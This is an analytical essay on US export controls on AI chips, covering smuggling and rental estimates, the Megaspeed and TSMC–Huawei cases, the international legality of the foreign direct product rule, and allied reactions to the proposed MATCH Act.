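Megaspeed is the most politically damaging case, although prosecutors have not announced any charges. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the difference of 50,000 chips as the maximum that could be missing. Some of those chips may have been in storage or in transit, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

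A Singaporean company that rented out chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers could have been acting lawfully at the time, but sending those chips to China without a licence would be diversion. Evidence that Megaspeed had Chinese customers therefore doesn't show that it smuggled anything.

The official account comes from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, and in May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for sales records. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean police and interviewed the company's chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

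BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*), 17 months after the inspection. It listed six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand at the same time, citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes this wording and points out that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place.

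The reason for the delay is now a political question. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that relies heavily on unnamed officials. Nvidia's general counsel reportedly emailed the BIS agents in August 2025, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had allowed the contact. The agents declined to meet, and Kessler told them to keep working "strictly by the book". The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work. None of this shows that Nvidia caused the delay. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had urged Commerce for months to list Megaspeed, according to *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026).

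Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the spying claims smears, and Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later. The chairmen of three House committees asked Huang, Nvidia's general counsel and Kessler to appear before Congress (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang*, 2026). A fourth chairman requested briefings six days later (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*). Senior Democrats on two House committees have asked Commerce whether anyone halted the inquiry (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has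 agreed to testify in the Senate. Nvidia has received subpoenas in criminal smuggling cases, but only as a witness (EconoTimes, *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

The suspicion alone is a problem for a training limit. The agency that would hold the evidence answers to a government with a strong interest in Nvidia's success, and other governments will have noticed how much trouble Congress has had finding out what happened.

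### The dies that TSMC made

In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC alerted the American government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025 and tightened its rules for chip plants the same week.

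The number of dies Huawei obtained is less certain than the fact that it obtained them. Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government officials, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two dies and has a peak speed of roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 79% of an H100's. Two million dies would therefore yield up to 790,000 H100 equivalents, or around 590,000 if a quarter of the processors failed during packaging, which is about the loss Allen reported.

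That is close to Epoch AI's median for all smuggled Nvidia chips, and it would add to that figure, because every case on Epoch AI's list involves Nvidia hardware. The dies also went to one company with the engineers to build large clusters. Smugglers had to move their chips through many intermediaries, while the TSMC orders were ordinary business between a chip plant and a customer. They also took place at a stage of production where inspectors are supposed to have their best chance of counting chips. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the dies.

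### Rented chips

Estimates of remote access are even vaguer. Chinese companies may be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents from cloud providers, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. The calculation starts from the roughly 16 million that the main American cloud companies hold and allows for what American AI laboratories rent. The high figure is closer to a limit on what could be available than to an estimate of what Chinese companies use. Cloud providers do not publish the real number, and they may not track it.

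Even the low figure for rentals matches Epoch AI's median for smuggling, so adding rentals to the smuggled total would at least double it. Rentals should be left out of a measure of lawbreaking, since American rules generally permitted them, though BIS now disputes some of them. But for a limit on training runs, rented chips matter as much as smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips in its total for China of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

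### Enforcement is small and slow

BIS has fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million a year to enforce controls on all civilian goods with military uses, not only chips, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. The purchases in the server case alone were worth more than twelve times that budget. BIS also relies on a few officers abroad, about a dozen in 2024, to visit foreign buyers of every kind of controlled product. Avellar and Grunewald also cite outdated technology as a problem.

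The Departments of Commerce and Justice point to 17 defendants charged in six semiconductor investigations under the current administration, including people in much smaller schemes. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* reports charges against two American citizens and two Chinese nationals. Its *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three more people who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment to China. These cases show that investigators can build cases, and the threat of prison probably deters some traders. But CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes that evasion is likely more common than officials suspect.

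Cooperation between governments has also been patchy. Singapore asked the United States for help with its own Megaspeed inquiry in September 2025. It says it received "limited information or assistance", as quoted in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The two countries had inspected the company together three months before that request.

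Detection takes far longer than training. Prosecutors say the server scheme began in about October 2023, and the Commerce Department inspection they describe took place in December 2025, about 26 months later. BIS had apparently become suspicious before the inspection, since it had already put a hold on shipments to the buyer. A developer with enough chips could complete eight 90-day training runs in 26 months. Investigators who arrive late can still cut off future supplies, which is useful for an export control, but they would be too late to enforce a limit on training because the developer could already have the model and copies of its weights.

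### Would China have more without the controls?

Despite evasion on this scale, the controls appear to have kept a large amount of compute out of China. Before they began, Nvidia supplied 90% of China's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and Chinese companies could order as much as they could afford. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other newly restricted markets had brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. A fifth of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide would be 4 million, but Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, including smuggled and domestically made chips. The comparison is crude, because American companies might have outbid Chinese ones even without the controls.

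Chinese buyers have also behaved as if smuggled chips were scarce. They spent almost $18 billion on the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, before Washington restricted it in April 2025. Some wanted it for running models, which it does well, but few companies would spend that much on a weakened chip if they could easily get enough of the best ones. The *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion worth of banned chips reached China in about three months after the restriction. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in July.

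Smuggled chips cost more, too. In two of Epoch AI's cases, the goods sold in China for 28% and 106% above the manufacturer's price. At those markups, the 32,500 H100s for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost between $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion instead of $1.1 billion. A wealthy laboratory could afford that, but it would have more trouble getting so many matching chips delivered on time, and without technical support when they broke down.

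So the controls probably slow China down. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about what one American laboratory, xAI, had at the end of 2025. An export control can succeed even if smugglers divert a few percent of the world's chips, because its purpose is to preserve a lead. A ceiling on training runs can tolerate much less smuggling. A developer could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days with about half a percent of the chips that smugglers have probably already brought into China.

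## Is it lawful and legitimate for one state to regulate foreign-made goods abroad?

To catch more smugglers, the United States needs police, customs records and inspectors in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Governments there have less reason to help if they think Washington had no right to make the rules. Few lawyers would dispute that the United States can require a licence for a chip leaving California, but its right to regulate chips that have never been in the country is contested.

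### The *Lotus* case

The *Lotus* judgment of 1927 strictly limits a state's power to send officials abroad but leaves it much more freedom to make rules about conduct there. The French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that Turkish criminal law did not apply to a Frenchman on a French ship. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The majority held that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to conduct abroad unless some rule forbids it.

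On that view, Malaysia would have to find a rule that forbids the FDPR. Many lawyers now think the state that claims the power must justify it. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, *Journal of Strategic Trade Control*, 2023) argues that a state needs a genuine connection with the people, property or conduct it regulates. The accepted grounds are territory, nationality, the protection of vital interests and, for a few grave crimes, universal concern. American courts have added a further ground, effects within the country, which is widely accepted in competition law but more controversial in other areas of law.

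### Applying the tests to a chip

The British accelerator from the earlier example is a hard case for the United States. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a Malaysian company buys it.

Britain, Taiwan and Malaysia can each claim territorial jurisdiction over parts of this business. The American connection is that some of TSMC's machines came from California, but they left the United States before TSMC made the chip. States also claim territorial jurisdiction over acts that begin abroad and end at home, such as a shot fired across a border, but no part of this sale ends in the United States.

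Under the nationality principle, a state can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. None of the three companies is American, but Nvidia is, so if Nvidia sold a Taiwanese-made chip to the same buyer, the United States could regulate the sale on this ordinary basis. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so nationality supports more of the chip controls than the arguments over the FDPR might suggest. It doesn't cover a Taiwanese server maker that resells an Nvidia chip, because the principle applies to a state's companies and not to the products they have sold.

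The effects doctrine covers foreign conduct with a "direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable" effect at home. A cartel in Europe can raise prices in Ohio without anyone else acting. For the accelerator to harm Americans, someone would have to divert it or rent it to a hostile user, combine it with thousands of others, train a dangerous model and use the model against the United States. Teter considers the causal chains behind the FDPR too speculative to meet this test.

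The remaining basis is the protective principle, on which the American government relies. It covers foreign conduct that threatens a state's security or other vital interests, and the usual examples are spying, counterfeiting its currency and conspiring to evade its immigration laws. International law lets the threatened state punish such acts because the country where they happen may have no reason to. The main legal question about the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) is whether selling an AI chip to a Malaysian company is comparable to such acts.

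### The Soviet gas pipeline

Governments disputed these principles in 1982. The Soviet Union was building a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan held Moscow responsible and banned exports of American equipment and technology for the pipeline. The ban stopped General Electric from shipping rotors to European turbine makers.

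The ban had gaps because companies in Britain and Italy already had some of the rotors and the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence to make them, according to *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983). On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment with American technology under licence. It applied even to contracts signed before the first sanctions. The Commerce Department estimated that the order affected about 13 licensees and seven subsidiaries.

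Part of the June order was an early, broader form of the FDPR. Until then, the rule for products of American technology had relied on foreign buyers of the technology promising in writing not to send the products to certain countries. The June order also covered companies that had made no such promise but were paying royalties or held a licence, so it changed their terms after they had bought the technology.

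The European Community sent a legal protest in August. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982) rejected each possible basis for the order:

- The order regulated what European companies did in Europe, which was outside American territory.
- A company has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office. A French subsidiary of an American company is therefore French, and "goods and technology do not have any nationality".
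- European exports to the Soviet Union had no direct and substantial effect in the United States of the kind the effects doctrine requires.
- Washington could not rely on the protective principle, because it had issued the order under the foreign policy section of its export law and not the national security section.

European governments also ordered their companies to deliver. France requisitioned the services of Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company. On 26 August, French police supervised the loading of its compressors onto a ship bound for the Soviet Union. That afternoon, the Commerce Department barred Dresser-France from all trade in American goods and technology. As other companies prepared to ship, Reagan narrowed such bans to oil and gas equipment, partly because officials feared that a broader ban would badly damage John Brown, a struggling British engineering company,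 and embarrass Margaret Thatcher.

A Dutch court soon had to decide whether the American order could excuse a broken contract. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, had agreed to sell geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, to a French company for use in the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver them because of the order, and the buyer sued in The Hague. The published case report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists the issues before the court as nationality, the protective principle and effects. The court found that none of these justified applying the order to Sensor, which was a Dutch company. On 17 September 1982 it ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones or pay 10,000 guilders for each day of delay.

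A Taiwanese court could in theory give TSMC a similar order today, but the threat behind the American rules would remain. Sensor only had to ship geophones it already had, whereas TSMC has to keep making chips. A Taiwanese court could not make Applied Materials send engineers from California to service the machines TSMC uses.

Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November, announcing "substantial agreement" with the allies on a tighter trade policy toward the Soviet bloc. Three hours later, the French foreign ministry said that France was "not a party" to any such agreement. Lifting the sanctions also ended the litigation in the United States, so no American court gave a final ruling on whether the June order was lawful. Perlow had little doubt that applying the order to foreign companies in Europe was illegal under international law.

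The US government never fully conceded that it had no right to regulate foreign-made goods abroad. *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell, 1984) recounts that Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam called the dispute a conflict between foreign policies that needed a diplomatic solution, and promised more consultation with allies. A study for Congress found that the embargo appeared to have damaged the alliance, while the Soviet Union "seems little affected".

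### Does the protective principle cover AI chips?

The American government now cites national security whenever it expands the FDPR. Voetelink suggests that it may have learned to do this from 1982, when citing foreign policy gave the Europeans an easy argument against its controls.

Voetelink concludes that the protective principle can in general justify the FDPR, though some versions more easily than others. The older national security version is straightforward because both the technology and the product are sensitive. The Huawei version also fits because American officials feared that Huawei's equipment could give the Chinese government secret access to telecoms networks, which would be a modern form of spying.

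The October 2022 rules on chips for China are harder to justify. Voetelink calls developing AI "a far cry" from spying or counterfeiting and says applying the protective principle to it is a big step. The best argument for doing so is that China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces. Voetelink wants the United States to explain more precisely how each rule protects its security, and thinks this would persuade other governments better than exempting a few of them.

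The advanced computing version covered chips bound for China when Voetelink wrote, but it now covers every destination. To justify controlling a sale to Malaysia, the United States also has to show a serious risk that the chip or its computing power will reach someone dangerous. It has some evidence, including the guilty plea in the Super Micro case and the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records. That evidence supports checks on resale in Malaysia much better than it supports a claim over chips in every country.

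Even good evidence may not be enough, because lawyers define the protective principle differently. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of the law, said in 1965 that the foreign conduct should be something that developed legal systems generally treat as a crime. Perlow used that test against the pipeline order, and selling a chip to a data centre would fail it too. The 2018 edition, which Teter quotes, refers to conduct "directed against the security of the state", which would not describe a British company selling chips to a Malaysian bank. Under Voetelink's looser version, the conduct need only put a vital interest at risk. The FDPR's legality depends heavily on which version is right, and no international court has decided.

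State practice could gradually settle the question, since customary international law develops from what states do and accept as law. Voetelink found little international criticism of the recent rules but warned against mistaking silence for consent. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2025) notes that the European Union has "carefully ventured" into extraterritorial measures against Russia despite opposing them in principle, and urges it to go further. This practice makes it harder for European governments to argue that all such measures are unlawful, though they can still object to particular chip controls.

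### Teter's objections

Teter is much more critical of the FDPR, but mainly of the Entity List versions, which can cover even an old laptop. Teter argues that the United States can hardly regard that laptop as a security threat if it sells the same one freely to almost everyone else. Teter thinks international law would probably defer to rules that identify specific dangerous products, even if those rules apply to many buyers. The advanced computing version is such a rule, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to it.

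Teter also notes that the United States suspended the extension of its rules to companies at least half owned by listed firms when China agreed to halt its export restrictions on rare earths. Teter takes this as strong evidence that the extension served economic policy and that the security justification was a pretext. That inference seems too quick, because governments also bargain over missiles, which are clearly a security matter, and armed forces need rare earths. The January 2026 policy on H200s is a bigger problem for the American position. If officials are willing to consider selling those chips to companies in China, it is harder to explain why a vital interest is at stake when a Malaysian company buys them.

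In American law, the argument depends on the Export Control Reform Act, which covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and says that unilateral controls should be limited to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. Since the 1804 *Charming Betsy* case, American courts have preferred to read unclear statutes as complying with international law. Teter therefore reads the act as giving BIS no power to go beyond what international law allows.

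A company that made this argument in court would probably lose. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington read the act broadly when Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, challenged its place on the Entity List. In another case that year, the same court compared claims that an agency has exceeded its powers under the act to a "Hail Mary" pass. Teter calls the Changji Esquel decision a poor reading of the statute but acknowledges that judges are reluctant to overrule the government on national security.

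### Trade law and China's complaint

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) from banning or restricting exports to one another. Article XXI exempts action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials, or arms and other supplies for armed forces, or be taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

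China complained to the WTO in December 2022, two months after the first US controls on advanced computing. The United States answered that the WTO was the wrong place to judge national security. The complaint has not produced a ruling, so nobody knows how a panel would apply the WTO's national security exception to AI chips.

Earlier cases suggest that a WTO panel would give the United States some, but not unlimited, discretion. In 2019, a panel ruling on Ukraine's complaint about Russian transit restrictions said that each country may generally define its own essential security interests. But it required good faith and said that members are not "free to elevate any concern" to that level. It accepted Russia's defence because relations with Ukraine had deteriorated into an emergency. In 2022, other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they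 found no emergency of that gravity. AI chips are more closely linked to military power than most steel is, but many of the buyers are ordinary companies, and the United States and China are not at war.

Even if China won, it would probably gain little. The losing side in a WTO dispute can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members because the United States has blocked appointments for years. An appeal therefore suspends the ruling indefinitely.

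Other courts are no more promising. The International Court of Justice could hear a claim that the FDPR violates another state's sovereignty, but only if the United States consented. The United States withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it. Foreign governments generally also need its consent to sue it in American courts.

### A rule against catastrophic risk

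Suppose that BIS required a licence for any chip used in a training run above 10^25 FLOP, whatever the developer's nationality, to prevent a disaster that could kill people everywhere. In some respects, this rule would be easier to defend than one designed to keep China behind. A state has no more vital interest than the survival of its population, and the United States would not need to argue that another country's technological progress is a threat in itself.

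Universal jurisdiction covers recognised international crimes such as piracy, slavery and genocide. Large training runs are not among them, even if they endanger everyone, and one state cannot add them on its own. Governments could agree by treaty to treat them as crimes.

The protective principle is more promising, though evidence of the threat would be a problem. Spying is a familiar harm to a state's security, whereas experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much compute it would take. The United States would need to explain why it chose 10^25 FLOP and show that it took the danger seriously at home. If it let American companies carry out larger training runs in Texas, other governments could reasonably doubt that it saw a smaller run in Malaysia as a threat to its survival.

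A WTO dispute over shrimp shows how much fair application and serious negotiation could matter. The United States had banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles from drowning in shrimp nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that conservation was a legitimate aim and noted that American shrimp boats had to follow similar rules. But it ruled that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. The United States then made its rules more flexible and tried to negotiate an agreement with the countries it had neglected. Malaysia challenged the revised version and lost in 2001, even though the negotiations had not yet produced an agreement.

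The shrimp case concerned access to the American market, so it does not settle whether the United States may regulate a sale between two foreign companies. But it suggests that a safety rule is more likely to survive a challenge under trade law if it also binds American companies, treats similar countries alike and comes with a serious offer to negotiate. The November 2026 rule, which exempts American companies, would fall short on the first two conditions if the United States tried to defend it as a limit on dangerous training.

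### Why should other countries accept it?

A rule can be lawful but not legitimate, meaning that the people it governs lack good reason to accept it. Malaysians did not elect the officials who wrote the American rules, and Malaysia's parliament did not approve the rules. BIS invited public comments on the November rule only after it had taken effect.

One reply is that foreign companies consented to the rules when they bought American technology. This argument is partly persuasive for a company that signed a written assurance, and a chip plant that orders American machines today knows about the foreign direct product rule. But the argument does not apply to a Malaysian buyer who never dealt with an American supplier. And as the European Communities insisted in 1982, a company cannot consent on behalf of its government.

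The Community also asked how Americans would react if the roles were reversed. American law prohibited companies in the United States from joining certain foreign boycotts. Yet Washington expected European companies to carry out American policy towards the Soviet Union, which the Community called an "unacceptable interference" in its affairs. China has since written its own extraterritorial rules, so American companies may now be subject to similar demands.

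Unequal treatment is harder to accept without an independent appeal. A Malaysian company that thinks BIS has misjudged it can apply for a licence or ask to be removed from a list, but BIS and other American agencies decide both requests. Its government can protest through diplomats, but has no independent tribunal to turn to if the United States refuses. An American competitor next door may not need a licence. Malaysian officials could fairly see this as a trade advantage for American companies, regardless of the rule's effect on safety.

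### If there is no time for a treaty

Someone could accept most of these complaints and still argue that the United States should act alone. Governments may need years to negotiate a treaty, while a frontier training run can take only months. BIS can write a rule and put it into force at once. If a catastrophe is possible within a few years, a rule that other countries resent may be better than a fair one that arrives too late. Malaysians would also benefit from avoiding the catastrophe, even though they were not consulted about the rule.

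Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state can plead necessity to excuse an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states it affects, and a state cannot use the excuse if it helped create the danger. The United States would struggle to meet these conditions if it restricted training runs abroad, because it could restrict its own developers first, and those developers do much of the frontier training that it would be calling a peril.

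Urgency is a good reason to act before a treaty exists, but it supports a domestic limit more strongly than an extraterritorial one. Most AI compute is in the United States, where Congress could limit training runs without asking other countries or raising questions about jurisdiction abroad. The FDPR could then stop developers from moving their runs to Johor to avoid that limit. A Malaysian official might still dislike the rule, but would no longer be enforcing a limit that American companies did not have to follow.

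## How have allies and partner countries responded?

The Netherlands and Japan make machines that advanced chip plants need, so a limit on new chips would require their cooperation. Both countries restricted exports of these machines in 2023, under their own laws and after negotiating with the United States. The Dutch government is now lobbying against an American bill that would extend US law to the same machines unless the Netherlands tightens its restrictions.

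### The 2023 controls on chipmaking machines

BIS's October 2022 rules stopped Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from supplying China's most advanced chip plants. Their Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML could still supply them. In late January 2023 the American, Japanese and Dutch governments reached an understanding, which they never published. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July, and the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines on 1 September. Immersion machines shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water to print finer lines. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China by not licensing their export.

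Neither government named China as the target. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), a letter from the trade minister to the Dutch lower house, calls the measures "country-neutral". Dutch officials had legal reasons for this. EU law sets the framework for controlling goods with both civilian and military uses, while each member state decides on individual licences, according to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2022). A member state may add products to its own list for public security reasons. But unlike the American Entity List, the restrictions apply to products and not to companies, according to a later government answer to the Tweede Kamer.

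Japan also worked from a list of goods, under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Neither country has an equivalent of the FDPR.

The three governments took months to align their rules, even though all of them wanted to. The Japanese rules took effect almost six months after the understanding, and the Dutch rules about seven months after. Meanwhile, China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. ASML attributed much of the rise to older orders, but the delay also gave Chinese plants a chance to stock up. A short delay at this stage of the supply chain has lasting effects because a machine delivered in those months can make chips for many years.

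### Exemptions for countries with matching controls

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS created new versions of the FDPR for foreign-made goods going to Russia. It exempted goods from countries that had adopted, or promised to adopt, substantially similar controls. The first list included the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

South Korea was not on the list of exempt countries, so its companies would have to ask Washington for permission to sell some of their own products. The government sent its trade minister to Washington, promised matching controls, and got an exemption within about two weeks, in early March.

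The exemption lets the ally keep authority over its own companies, which deal with officials at home, and lets the United States get the restriction it wants without having to enforce it abroad. Most of the exempted governments had already decided to punish Russia, though, so only South Korea's case offers much evidence that the method changed a government's timetable.

BIS used the same method in December 2024, when it extended its authority over foreign-made chipmaking machines. It exempted more than thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but the new rules applied to machines from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. By then the Dutch government already required its own export licenses for two older immersion lithography models, and it extended the requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

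The exempted countries did not have to copy the American rules exactly. The Netherlands still restricts only some exports of immersion lithography machines to China, according to *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026). ASML can also still service many machines there. American lawmakers now want to close that gap.

### What the MATCH Act would require

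Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the U.S. Senate in April 2026 with Republican Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. The bill contains two demands for every allied country that makes important chipmaking equipment.

The first is a ban on sending certain machines anywhere in China. Exporters would need a licence, and the policy would be to refuse it. The list includes every immersion DUV machine, the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory, and equipment for etching at very low temperatures and for depositing cobalt. It also includes anything that already needs an American licence for China. Officials would add other equipment if China cannot make enough of it, at sufficient quality, to meet 75% of the demand from China and the other countries of concern.

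The second demand is that allies stop selling almost any relevant item to the plants of five Chinese chipmakers: SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, ChangXin Memory and Yangtze Memory. It also covers Chinese producers of chipmaking equipment, other Chinese plants that make advanced chips, and many of these companies' affiliates and partners. Allies would also have to stop servicing machines that these plants already own. The definition of servicing includes repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates and training, so a plant could keep its ASML machine but lose the help it needs to run it well.

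The bill would exempt foreign-owned plants in China from the countrywide ban if the plants existed when the bill became law. That should protect the large memory plants Samsung and SK Hynix run there.

The bill would give allies 150 days to align with its controls. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce and State departments would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would "materially undermine" American security. Commerce would then impose the controls itself. It could claim jurisdiction over the ally's machines because the bill covers foreign products with any American content, and even products that contain a chip presumed to come from a plant with American equipment. Like the December 2024 rules, this covers practically every modern machine.

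Commerce could also restrict the American components that go into a machine. For example, it could let Cymer export light sources from San Diego to ASML in the Netherlands on condition that ASML does not put them in a machine for Shanghai. This is easier to defend under international law than claiming jurisdiction over the whole machine, because the component leaves from American territory.

If an ally later adopted matching controls, Commerce could lift its own. If officials then concluded that the ally had weakened its controls, Commerce would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days.

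The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is a somewhat milder version of the bill:

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| First official review of equipment and plants | 60 days | 90 days |
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time waiver | Up to 90 days more | Up to 60 days more |
| Licences for the targeted plants | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
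| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both waivers require the ally to be taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. If the president signed the Senate version on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027, or until 28 August with the full waiver. Under the House version, they would have until 28 August, or until 27 October with the waiver. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 both took more than 150 days after the governments had reached a deal, so the Senate's 150-day deadline looks too short even for a willing ally.

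Lawmakers want to attach the Match Act to the annual defence bill. Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reports that Congress was due to vote later in December. But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considers the proposal too broad and thinks it may slip to 2027 if Congress can't amend it in time. He still expects enough support for tighter controls of some kind.

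### The sponsors' case

In the opening section of the MATCH Act, the sponsors argue that AI is changing the balance of military power and that the United States and its allies still lead in the machines needed to make advanced chips. They also argue that China is exploiting gaps between the allies' rules. If Lam Research is barred from servicing a machine in a SMIC plant but a Japanese competitor can service the one beside it, the American restriction costs Lam money and does little harm to SMIC. Ricketts believes the machines must be blocked to stop China from developing its own chip industry, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

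The sponsors also favour negotiation. In their text, they call a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" the "best and most sustainable path to alignment". On this view, the deadline is meant to make the talks succeed. American officials have been asking allies to tighten their controls since 2022 and gaps remain, so an ally that can always postpone its answer may never give one. South Korea's quick agreement in 2022 supports this argument. The same argument would apply to a limit on frontier training, because one major supplier outside the regime could equip new chip plants that nobody inspects.

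The House version also addresses competition from allies, forbidding any use of the waiver that would harm the technology leadership of American companies relative to allied ones. Wanting a level playing field is reasonable, but the clause would make it harder for a Dutch official to believe that the bill is only about China's army.

### The European objections

The Dutch government objects most to the bill's reach. A foreign ministry spokesperson told *Politico* that each country sets its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions go "far, far too far" (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*,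 citing the Dutch broadcaster NOS). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami (Chen (2026), *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense*, a Chinese state newspaper article relaying Reuters). The newspaper has an obvious interest in a split between allies, but Jetten's remark is consistent with the other Dutch statements.

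At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing *Politico*, also quotes him as saying that European controls are effective, that there is "no leakage", and that the EU is ready to coordinate more closely "on an equal footing".

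Šefčovič and the American sponsors may both be right about the facts. Leakage would normally mean exports that break European rules, while the sponsors mainly worry about exports that those rules allow. When ASML sells an older immersion machine to a Chinese plant under a Dutch licence, nothing has leaked, but the plant has a machine that Congress wants to deny it. The disagreement is over how much of this trade is dangerous, and the Dutch government wants to decide that for itself.

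The Dutch government also faces a legal difficulty. *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, records its position that it must treat countries neutrally, judge each application on its merits, and not turn export control into an export ban. The MATCH Act calls for roughly the opposite, with refusals decided in advance for one group of countries. Both versions of the Act accept allied policies with "the same practical effect", so the Netherlands could keep its neutral wording and refuse every Chinese application. But officials would then find it hard to claim that they were still judging each case.

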